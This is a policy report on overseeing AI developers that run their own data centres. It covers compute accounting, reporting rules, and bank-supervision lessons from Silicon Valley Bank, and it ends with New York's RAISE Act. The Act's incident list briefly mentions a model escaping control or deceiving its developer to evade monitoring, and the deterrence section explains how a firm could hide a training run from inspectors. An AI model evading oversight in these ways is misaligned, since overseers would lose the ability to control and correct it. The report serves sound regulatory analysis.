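# Overseeing AI companies that run their own data centres: prudential regulation, whistleblower schemes and on-site inspection

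## Why an AI company that runs its own data centres is harder to oversee

An AI data centre is a building or campus that holds at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the electricity supply, cooling and fast network that let them work together on one job. Developers use these sites to train AI models, which can take months, and then to run the finished models for customers and their own staff. People in the field call the processing power compute and count it in operations, each a single multiplication or addition.

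Such a data centre costs so much that many developers rent computing power instead. A compute provider is any firm that makes large-scale computing power available for AI, whether to customers or to its own teams. Providers that sell to outside customers are cloud companies. When a developer rents, a second company learns something about what the developer is doing. This matters to governments because regulators otherwise depend largely on what developers report about themselves.

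In March 2024, researchers mostly from Oxford University or the Centre for the Governance of AI examined how much a regulator could use that second company. Their paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), compares cloud companies with banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. A cloud company could likewise secure the models on its machines, record how customers use them, check what customers declare, and cut off those who break the rules.

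### What a cloud company can see

The plainest evidence is the bill. A cloud company knows which chips a customer has booked and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly falsify that record, because the supplier writes it and expects payment on it. Chip hours convert into compute by multiplication. Suppose a customer books 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second (roughly the level of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip), for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Suppose too that the chips average 34% of their peak speed, a rate that Heim and colleagues assume for a large training run. Then the customer can have performed

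50,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.34 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

That is a little over 10^26, the threshold in the main US reporting rules for AI training, federal and state.

The figure is only an upper limit, because the same chips could have trained twenty smaller models or answered customers' questions for three months. Network and power data help distinguish these cases. Chips that train one large model exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the outside world. A busy chip also draws far more electricity than an idle one. Commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collect this kind of data already, to tune their services. They cannot normally see the customer's code or training data, and a customer can also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down.

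### What goes missing when provider and customer are one firm

A self-operated data centre is run by the company that trains or runs AI models in it, or by a firm closely tied to that company. Like a cloud company, the operator counts chip hours and monitors its network, if only to find broken machines. But no outside firm bills the AI company for computing, so there is no record that two companies with opposed interests have both accepted. The people who would report a large training run answer to the same chief executive as the people who carried it out. A cloud company's strongest power is to cut off a customer, but a company that has decided to break a rule is unlikely to shut off its own chips.

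Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape a provider's duties by labelling its computing "internal". A rule drafted this way closes the obvious loophole, but the company still reports on itself, once as developer and once as provider.

The paper argues that compute providers need oversight of their own if regulators are to rely on their reports. It proposes ad hoc investigations and spot checks for all providers, perhaps a registry of chip sales, and perhaps a licence like those held by operators of critical infrastructure. When the provider and developer are the same firm, or close partners, both profit from fast AI development. A truthful report might bring a review or a delay, so both have a reason to file a false one and neither has much reason to expose the other. The paper calls these incentives to collude "unusually strong" and concludes that such arrangements need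 extra outside scrutiny and reporting.

They write that a whistleblower scheme "could assist" in finding violations. In the longer term, prudential regulation "may be needed" to ensure that a provider is fit for its role, and the government could make an operating licence or the supply of advanced chips conditional on compliance. They also suggest using antitrust law and other means to limit the partnerships where the incentives to collude are strongest.

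The hedged verbs are fair, because a great deal is missing. The authors do not say what the prudential rules would contain or which agency would enforce them. They do not say what a whistleblower would report, to whom, or with what protection or reward. They give no frequency for spot checks and no test for when a partnership counts as close. Most awkwardly, they want the rules to ensure "sufficient independence" between providers and their customers. That is a workable aim for two companies with a contract between them. At Google the provider and the customer are parts of one group, and independence could mean anything from a separate reporting line to a forced break-up. (The authors say themselves that the paper is no finished blueprint.)

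The passage also argues only from incentives and cites no case of a company misreporting its compute. Those incentives seem enough to justify checking, but they don't show how often companies would cheat.

### The reporting duty of 2023

The US government briefly required owners of large clusters, which are groups of linked computers that can share a job, to identify themselves. President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It required companies that owned or were developing such clusters to report their existence, location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters with a combined capacity above 10^20 operations per second, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The duty fell on the owner regardless of who used the machines, so it covered data centres that AI companies ran themselves.

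The threshold for reporting a cluster was so high that a company could train a reportable model on a cluster it did not have to report. A cluster just under the threshold, running at 34% of its peak, would take about 34 days to pass 10^26 operations, the point at which a model had to be reported. Heim and colleagues noted that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

The order was weaker on verification. Developers had to report their own large training runs, while cloud companies had to report only the runs of foreign customers. An American company training a model in its own American data centre therefore filed the reports on both the cluster and the model, and the order set out no method for verifying either. The order drew its domestic powers from the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information about the country's industrial base.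 Heim and colleagues judged this an insufficient basis for continuing oversight.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Much of what the public knows about these sites now comes from outsiders. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maps large data centres from satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power use from the cooling equipment on the roofs. Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom* that these estimates can be off by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. More seriously, Epoch AI's researchers concede in *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, PurePC's article on the same map, that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much.

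### Who owns frontier compute in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google held the most, thanks to its own chips, called TPUs. The five companies are still building rapidly, and Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts their capital spending at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

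The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips. The table combines the two.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
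|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The wide intervals for Google and Meta result from the oversight problem, because Epoch AI cannot tell how they divide their chips between the frontier laboratory, cloud customers and products such as search and advertising.

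Google, Meta and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, come closest to full ownership. So do Microsoft and Amazon, which have enormous fleets of data centres, though their own AI laboratories appear less advanced. Meta rents some capacity from Google and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI, and outside investors jointly own some of the former xAI sites. SpaceX now rents out capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

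Ordinary rental is at the other end, with the developer as one customer among many. Anthropic has been the clearest example. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, compete with it and buy its products. These suppliers have a financial stake in Anthropic's progress, which gives them the incentive to collude that worries Heim and colleagues. But they might also be glad to see a regulator slow down a rival, so a cloud company with a competing laboratory might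 turn out to be a rather willing informant.

The exclusive partnership falls between the two, in that another firm owns a site and one developer fills it under a long contract. At a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, the energy company SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre under a 20-year lease to OpenAI, which has arranged for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there (OpenAI, 2026). Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, and Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its spending on compute. Such sites formally have an outside operator, but that operator's investment depends on a single tenant, so it is poorly placed to report that tenant to the government.

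Operators also differ in how much they could report. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the power supply, the building, the chips and the computing service may each belong to a different company. A landlord who provides only a powered building can read an electricity meter, while a firm that runs the machines can also see chip hours and network traffic. A law that requires "the data centre operator" to report, without defining the term, could therefore apply to a company that has almost no information to give.

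OpenAI is moving towards owning its data centres. It is designing and developing a 3.2-gigawatt site in Effingham County, Georgia, and OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) lists the financing and operating model among the points still undecided. The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre* reports that the company is looking for partners to help fund and build the site. By November 2026 OpenAI was making promises about "the campuses we own and operate", in a press release quoted in Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*.

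Renting from many suppliers at once also limits what outsiders can observe, because each supplier sees only its own portion of the work, while the developer alone sees the total and knows what it was for. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different kinds of chip across its clouds, and both it and OpenAI have been looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. More than 60% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the company does not disclose how it decides the split.

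### Three ways to replace the missing witness

Prudential regulation, which comes from banking, sets standing rules on a company's soundness, covering matters such as its reserves, internal controls, governance and fitness to operate. A supervisor enforces these rules and can restrict the business. Supervision is continuous, and officials may demand information beyond the standard reports and use judgement about what to require. An AI company with its own data centres might have to keep logs of chip use that its engineers cannot edit, or put compute reporting under an executive who has no stake in the next model. The supervisor can act on weak controls alone, without first catching a particular lie, but works largely from what the company hands over.

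A whistleblower scheme gives insiders a channel for reporting wrongdoing, with protection from retaliation and sometimes a reward. A large training run needs many people, and some of them will know its real size and purpose, which no meter can record. The scheme also costs little to run. But officials cannot control when a tip arrives, staff may hold shares worth more than any reward, and a company that wants to hide something can tell fewer people about it.

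In an on-site inspection, officials visit the premises, with or without notice, to examine equipment and records and to question staff. They can count chips and check that the declared uses of a data centre add up to the work its chips could have done, which is called compute accounting. Third-party auditors, by contrast, are private bodies that the company usually chooses and pays. Inspections have limited coverage because a visit lasts days while a training run lasts months, and because inspectors have to know which building to visit.

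### When cheating stops paying

Economists who study law-breaking start from a simple condition. Let G be what a firm gains by cheating, p the probability that the authorities detect it, and F everything the firm then loses, including fines, lost business and suspended permits. The firm gains nothing by cheating, on average, if

p × F ≥ G.

Suppose a hypothetical company must report a training run and then wait three months for a review. Skipping the report would gain it $200 million, but it would lose $500 million if caught. Inspectors alone have a 20% chance of catching it, so its expected loss is 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million, which is less than it gains by cheating.

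Now add a whistleblower scheme that would expose the same violation with a probability of 30%. If the two tools work independently, the company escapes only when both fail, and the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44.

The expected loss rises to $220 million, and cheating no longer pays. Neither tool would have been enough alone.

Treating inspections and whistleblowing as independent is a strong assumption, because the same precautions defeat both. Suppose half of all violations are hidden in a building that no inspector knows about, and only a handful of staff are informed. Inspectors find none of these, and whistleblowers expose 5%. Of the other, careless half, inspectors find 40% and whistleblowers expose 55%. Inspectors still find 20% of all violations and whistleblowers 30%, but the combined chance of detection is now 5% for hidden violations and 73%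 for careless ones, or 39% overall. The expected loss falls to $195 million, just short of what is needed.

A company that plans to cheat will choose the careful method rather than a random one, and its expected loss will then be only $25 million.

One oversight tool can also make another more effective. If an engineer tells inspectors about the unlisted building, an inspection that had almost no chance of finding it becomes easy, and the two tools together catch more violations than the formula predicts. Without such a tip, if the chance of detection is 5%, the potential loss must exceed $4 billion to outweigh a gain of $200 million. Few legislatures would set a fine that high, but losing an operating licence or the supply of new chips could cost a frontier developer that much or more.

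## Bank supervision and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have long had the power to restrict a bank's business, or close it, without first proving that anyone broke the law. In the United States, several agencies share this work. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and some banks directly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter, and each state supervises the banks it has chartered.

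The usual case for these powers is that a bank's owners keep the profits from risky lending while other people bear much of the loss. Most depositors have no reason to monitor the bank themselves, because the FDIC insures each of them up to $250,000 per bank.

### Capital requirements

A bank must fund part of its assets with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators compare that capital with the bank's assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. Under the standard US rules the weight is 0% for government bonds, 50% for most home mortgages and 100% for most business loans.

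Suppose a bank has $2 billion of government bonds, $4 billion of mortgages and $4 billion of business loans. Its risk-weighted assets are

0 × $2 billion + 0.5 × $4 billion + 1 × $4 billion = $6 billion.

If its shareholders' equity is $480 million, its capital ratio is 480 / 6,000 = 8%. The minimum is 4.5%, but the bank needs a further 2.5-point buffer, or 7% in total, to pay dividends freely.

If the bank then writes off $120 million of business loans, its capital falls to $360 million, its risk-weighted assets to $5.88 billion and its ratio to 6.1%. This is inside the buffer, so the bank may pay out only part of its profits in dividends and bonuses. A second loss of the same size takes the ratio to 4.2%, below the minimum. US law then requires the supervisor to act, under a process called prompt corrective action. The bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and it needs permission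 to open branches or buy other firms. The restrictions tighten as capital falls further, and end in closure.

The formula leaves out a large risk. Government bonds have a weight of zero because the government will almost certainly repay them, but a long-term bond still loses market value when interest rates rise. If this bank's bonds fell by 15%, it would lose $300 million on paper, and its capital at market prices would be $180 million, or 3%. Most US banks are allowed to leave such losses out of the calculation until they sell the bonds, so this one would still report 8%.

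### How supervisors examine a bank

A ratio covers only what its formula counts, so supervisors also judge how managers run the bank, and they do most of this in private. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the routine at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where all six authors worked, based on discussions with supervisors, internal guidelines and staff time records up to 2014.

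The largest banks submit daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors can demand any other report or data that a bank produces. Supervisors are particularly interested in what managers send to the board, because it shows them what the directors know. They also meet managers regularly and ask several of them the same question, because conflicting answers may point to a problem. They receive so many documents that they mostly look for changes.

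Supervisors can open a formal examination when something looks wrong. The examination team requests information, writes down the questions it wants to answer, tests records and sometimes individual transactions, presents its conclusions to the bank's managers and sends a written report. Smaller banks get one full examination a year instead. In 2014, staff supervising the largest firms spent only about 13% of their time on examinations of a single firm and another 16% on reviews across several firms.

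Supervisors turn all this into ratings, normally once a year. The scheme for individual banks, CAMELS, is named after its components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). A poor rating can block mergers and new branches.

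Supervisors' ratings of banks are confidential, which encourages banks to be frank and avoids frightening depositors, but also prevents outsiders from judging the supervisors. The public can read Silicon Valley Bank's ratings only because the Fed waived confidentiality after the bank failed, according to the Fed's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*.

In the mildest formal finding, a "matter requiring attention", examiners tell the board to fix a problem within a reasonable time, or immediately if it is urgent. A memorandum of understanding is stronger. It is a confidential agreement that usually covers several failings and often restricts the bank until it has dealt with them. Cease-and-desist orders and other formal actions have legal force, and the Fed publishes most of them. A bank that disobeys one may face fines, limits on its growth or an order to sell assets.

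Supervisors are allowed to skip these steps, but they seldom use the stronger ones. From January 2011 to November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 ordinary findings and 160 urgent ones to the largest firms, and took roughly 40 stronger actions. The ordinary findings it closed in that period had been open for an average of 1.4 years.

Each of the largest firms has its own supervisory team. In 2014 the teams at the New York Fed had between 8 and 21 members, with an average of 12. Around nine specialists in credit, liquidity and other risks worked alongside each team, so a typical firm had about 20 people assigned to it. The teams used to spend about 90% of their hours in offices at the firm they supervised. By 2014 this had dropped to 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own building, partly to keep them independent.

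Eisenbach and colleagues did not try to measure whether any of this works.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. When interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the bonds lost value, and start-ups that were short of new investment began to withdraw their cash.

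After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the Fed's own conduct that year. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings on the day it closed, about three times as many as similar banks. The table compares what supervisors had learned with what they did about it, and draws on the summary and the review's chapter on supervision.

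| Date | What supervisors had learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | The bank managed interest-rate risk poorly | Gave advice, but issued no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Its planning for a loss of deposits had basic flaws | Issued six findings and kept the rating at "strong" |
| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three urgent findings |
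| August 2022 | The weaknesses were widespread | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and planned a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Its interest-rate models were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | The bank had "significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Fed's Board |

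After more than seven months of work, the memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed. The version the review cites is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

The bank failed in three days. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds, lost $1.8 billion on them after tax and needed to raise $2.25 billion of capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. The two sums together equalled about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites an FDIC estimate that the failure would cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion.

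The bank's problems did not show up under the capital rules. In August 2022 the Fed gave the bank's capital its highest rating, and rules from 2019 allowed the bank to leave unrealised losses on the bonds it held for sale out of its reported capital. Under the earlier rules, its reported capital in December 2022 would have been $1.9 billion lower.

A witness told Congress, in the House Oversight Committee's *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), that examiners had drifted from core financial risks into something like management consulting. The list of open findings gives this criticism some support, since 13 of the 31 concerned information technology, data or computer security and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But six concerned liquidity, and supervisors had issued them 16 months before the run. Distraction might explain why supervisors were late to diagnose the bond losses,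 but it can't explain why so little followed from the liquidity findings they had already made.

### Why they did not act in time

The bank had moved to a new supervisory team in 2021, when its assets passed $100 billion. By that autumn the new team was considering a "deficient" rating for its governance. The team held back because the previous supervisors had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and colleagues thought the evidence was too thin to reverse that rating so soon. The Fed then allowed a six-month delay, to August 2022, in the bank's first ratings under the large-bank system.

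Authority was also unclear. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco formally set the ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from staff at the Board in Washington, who also evaluated the Reserve Bank's performance. Enforcement actions against a bank this large needed the Board staff's approval, and the California regulator also had to review the draft memorandum. Officials delayed the memorandum while they considered whether upcoming examinations might add to it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the approach "too deliberative".

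The bank could often satisfy a measure without reducing the risk. After it failed its own liquidity stress tests, it arranged some extra funding but also switched to less cautious assumptions. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach of its interest-rate limits by changing its model of how long depositors would stay. American Banker reports that Fed staff told GAO their pressure had led the bank to replace its board chair, chief risk officer and treasurer. GAO still judged that the San Francisco Fed's actions "lacked urgency".

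The simple condition for deterrence, p × F ≥ G, assumes that detection leads to a penalty. If supervisors detect a problem with probability p and act in time on a detected problem with probability q, the expected penalty is p × q × F. A supervisor who notices 90% of problems and acts in time on a tenth of them deters no better than one who notices 9% and always acts in time. At Silicon Valley Bank, p was high, at least for governance and liquidity, and more reports would have done little to raise q.

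A second review, by the outside firm Starling Advisory Group, supports much of this account. The Fed announced the review's preliminary findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known of the main vulnerabilities by March 2022. Starling blamed unclear authority and a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain.

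The two reviews disagree about why supervisors were cautious. Barr's blamed looser rules after 2018 and pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks. Staff described that pressure in interviews, but no written policy required it. Starling found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision until October 2021, caused the delays. The independence of both reviewers can be questioned. Barr was judging his own institution and blaming a predecessor, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has objected to Starling's connections to Quarles. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, notes that Starling's preliminary findings assess three earlier government reviews, so they are less conclusive than a new investigation might be.

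Some of Barr's case rests on records rather than recollection. In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Supervisors scheduled more than 40% fewer hours for the bank in 2020 than in 2017, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

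One proposed remedy would limit the supervisor's discretion. Prompt corrective action already does this, but only low capital triggers it. GAO suggested adding other triggers in 2011, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). In 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring them. A rule might, for instance, stop a bank from growing after it fails two liquidity tests. Such a rule would probably have caught Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, if the bank could not choose the tests' assumptions. GAO also found in November 2024 that the Fed had no enforceable standards on corporate governance, which may have delayed stronger action.

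### Does supervision make banks safer?

A single failure is weak evidence of how well supervision works in general, especially when confidentiality hides the successes. Economists have therefore looked for cases where similar banks received different amounts of supervision.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses the Fed's division into 12 districts to estimate the effect of closer supervision. A bank that ranks among the largest in a district of small banks would be unremarkable in New York. Time records confirmed that supervisors spent more time on top-ranked banks, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. The paper matches these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The banks with more supervision held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns. Strikingly, they still grew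 as fast and were as profitable. These findings depend on how similar the matched banks were.

Supervision of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and four neighbouring states fell after their regional supervisory office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Of its 48 supervisory staff, 37 left rather than move, and the number of examinations fell from 261 to 173 a year. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that thrifts in the district then took more risk than those elsewhere, and that this led to more costly failures. The thrifts' health did not prompt the move, so it comes close to an experiment. However, Texas also had an oil and property boom and bust in those years, which any comparison with other regions has to allow for.

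Who supervises a bank also matters. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examinations on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave to the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

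None of the three papers measures how quickly supervisors act after finding a serious problem. Their finding that supervisory attention and strictness reduce risk on average is compatible with a disastrous delay at one bank.

### Regulatory capture

Supervisors with this much discretion may come to favour the firms they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. The cause can be material, as when an examiner hopes for a well-paid job at the bank, or cultural, because people who spend years among bankers may begin to see risks as bankers do. The secrecy of supervision makes both kinds of capture harder to detect.

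The Fed requires the head of each large-bank team to change banks at least every five years, barring special circumstances, and the New York Fed applies the limit to the whole team. Eisenbach and colleagues found that team heads at the New York Fed stayed only 2.3 years on average. US law also requires a one-year cooling-off period before a senior examiner can work for a bank he or she has overseen. About half of the teams' work is "horizontal" reviews, in which examiners ask several banks the same questions at once, so a lenient judgement on one bank stands out.

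These remedies have drawbacks, and several appeared in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. A new team brought a fresh view in 2021, but it needed time to learn about the bank and hesitated to contradict its predecessors. Supervisors seem to have delayed a stronger message on liquidity partly because they were waiting for a horizontal review in 2023. Oversight of the supervisors did not help either. Board staff rated the San Francisco Fed's work "strong" or "effective" every year from 2018 to 2022.

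Claims of capture are also hard to prove. Barr's review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors. Agarwal and his co-authors tested whether state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking, and found no support for this. Concern for the local economy and, to some extent, fewer resources fitted the data better, and a cooling-off period would not address either of them.

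### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, has moved supervision towards what she calls material financial risks. In January 2026 she told bankers, in *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, that the Fed had published its supervisory operating principles for the first time the previous October. She finished reorganising the Fed's bank oversight unit in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026).

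The OCC and the FDIC went further with a binding rule on 27 August 2026. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* explains that the agencies' examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual breach of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Examiners can still record lesser weaknesses as "observations", but banks need not correct them.

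The rule should cut the number of findings about paperwork. Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity problems would presumably have met the new standard for a finding. It is less clear whether its weak board and internal audit would have, because bad governance causes real harm but does so indirectly. The rule does not bind the Fed, but the Fed's supervision of the bank in 2020 and 2021 illustrates the danger of relying on advice. Examiners gave only advice about interest-rate risk, which the bank was free to ignore.

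Other changes aim to reduce delay. Fed examiners now send monthly reports of unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. In October 2026 Bowman announced that five regions would replace the 12 districts for supervision, each with one leader accountable for all supervision in the region. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) adds that examiners will stay where they are and keep their current banks. A single accountable leader is a sensible response to the confusion of 2022, though that leader may still prefer to wait for more evidence.

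*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that Bowman also plans to raise the asset thresholds at which tougher standards begin and to adjust them every five years for inflation and economic growth. Banks would then stay under lighter supervision for longer, which may be reasonable for those that grow with the economy. But Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, and Barr's review found that the Fed had no defined plan for moving it from one level of supervision to the next.

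## Prudential rules for AI companies: New York's new office and two fuller proposals

No American regulator supervises AI companies the way the Fed supervises banks. New York has come closest, because it has given the job to its financial regulator. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets up an office called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

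The legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that its duties lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the Act close to SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026.

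Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that each had, together with their affiliates, over $500 million of revenue in the previous year.

### What companies must tell New York

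A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the statement to give the company's names, its main address, the address of each New York office, three contacts and a list of owners. DIGIT publishes the names of the companies that have filed and divides its running costs among them.

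The list of owners could reveal close financial ties that make a compute provider an unreliable source of evidence against its customer. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50% (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). A private AI developer would therefore have to name a cloud company that owned 10% of it, but would no longer have to once its own shares traded on a stock exchange. Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so Google presumably has to name only Alphabet.

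Every three months, large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping control.

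This duty matters a great deal for companies with their own data centres, because an unreleased model there may never run on anyone else's machines. But DIGIT receives only the company's summary of its own assessment. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so a dangerous use that begins on 1 January may not appear in a filing until 30 April. A company can also ask DIGIT for a different schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that companies consider whether to seek a less frequent one.

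The Act also applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only in its Californian offices, the model would seem to fall outside the Act until the company released it.

The fastest duty concerns critical safety incidents. A developer must report one to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The definition covers four events:

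- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that anyone needs to run the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

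Only the last of these can happen before any harm is done. If thieves copied a model's weights and did nothing with them, the company would have no incident to report. The earlier version of the Act was broader. According to the law firm Jones Walker, its reportable incidents included the theft or escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls. Under either version, a company that only hid a large training run would have no incident to report.

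Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new model. California requires identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But California allows 15 days to report an incident and does not require disclosure statements, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. The agency that oversees California's law also has no broad power to write rules. Neither state's law requires developers to report how much compute they own, where the chips are or what they are used for.

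### Can DIGIT examine a company or enter its premises?

The final Act contains no clause that lets DIGIT examine a company, inspect its equipment or enter its buildings. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity. That may well be right, but the department would still need legal power to examine or inspect companies.

The department does have some general powers. Section 306 of the state's Financial Services Law, *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records*, lets the superintendent subpoena witnesses and records for a hearing or investigation. It is unclear how far this power extends to the RAISE Act, which is part of the General Business Law rather than the banking or insurance laws.

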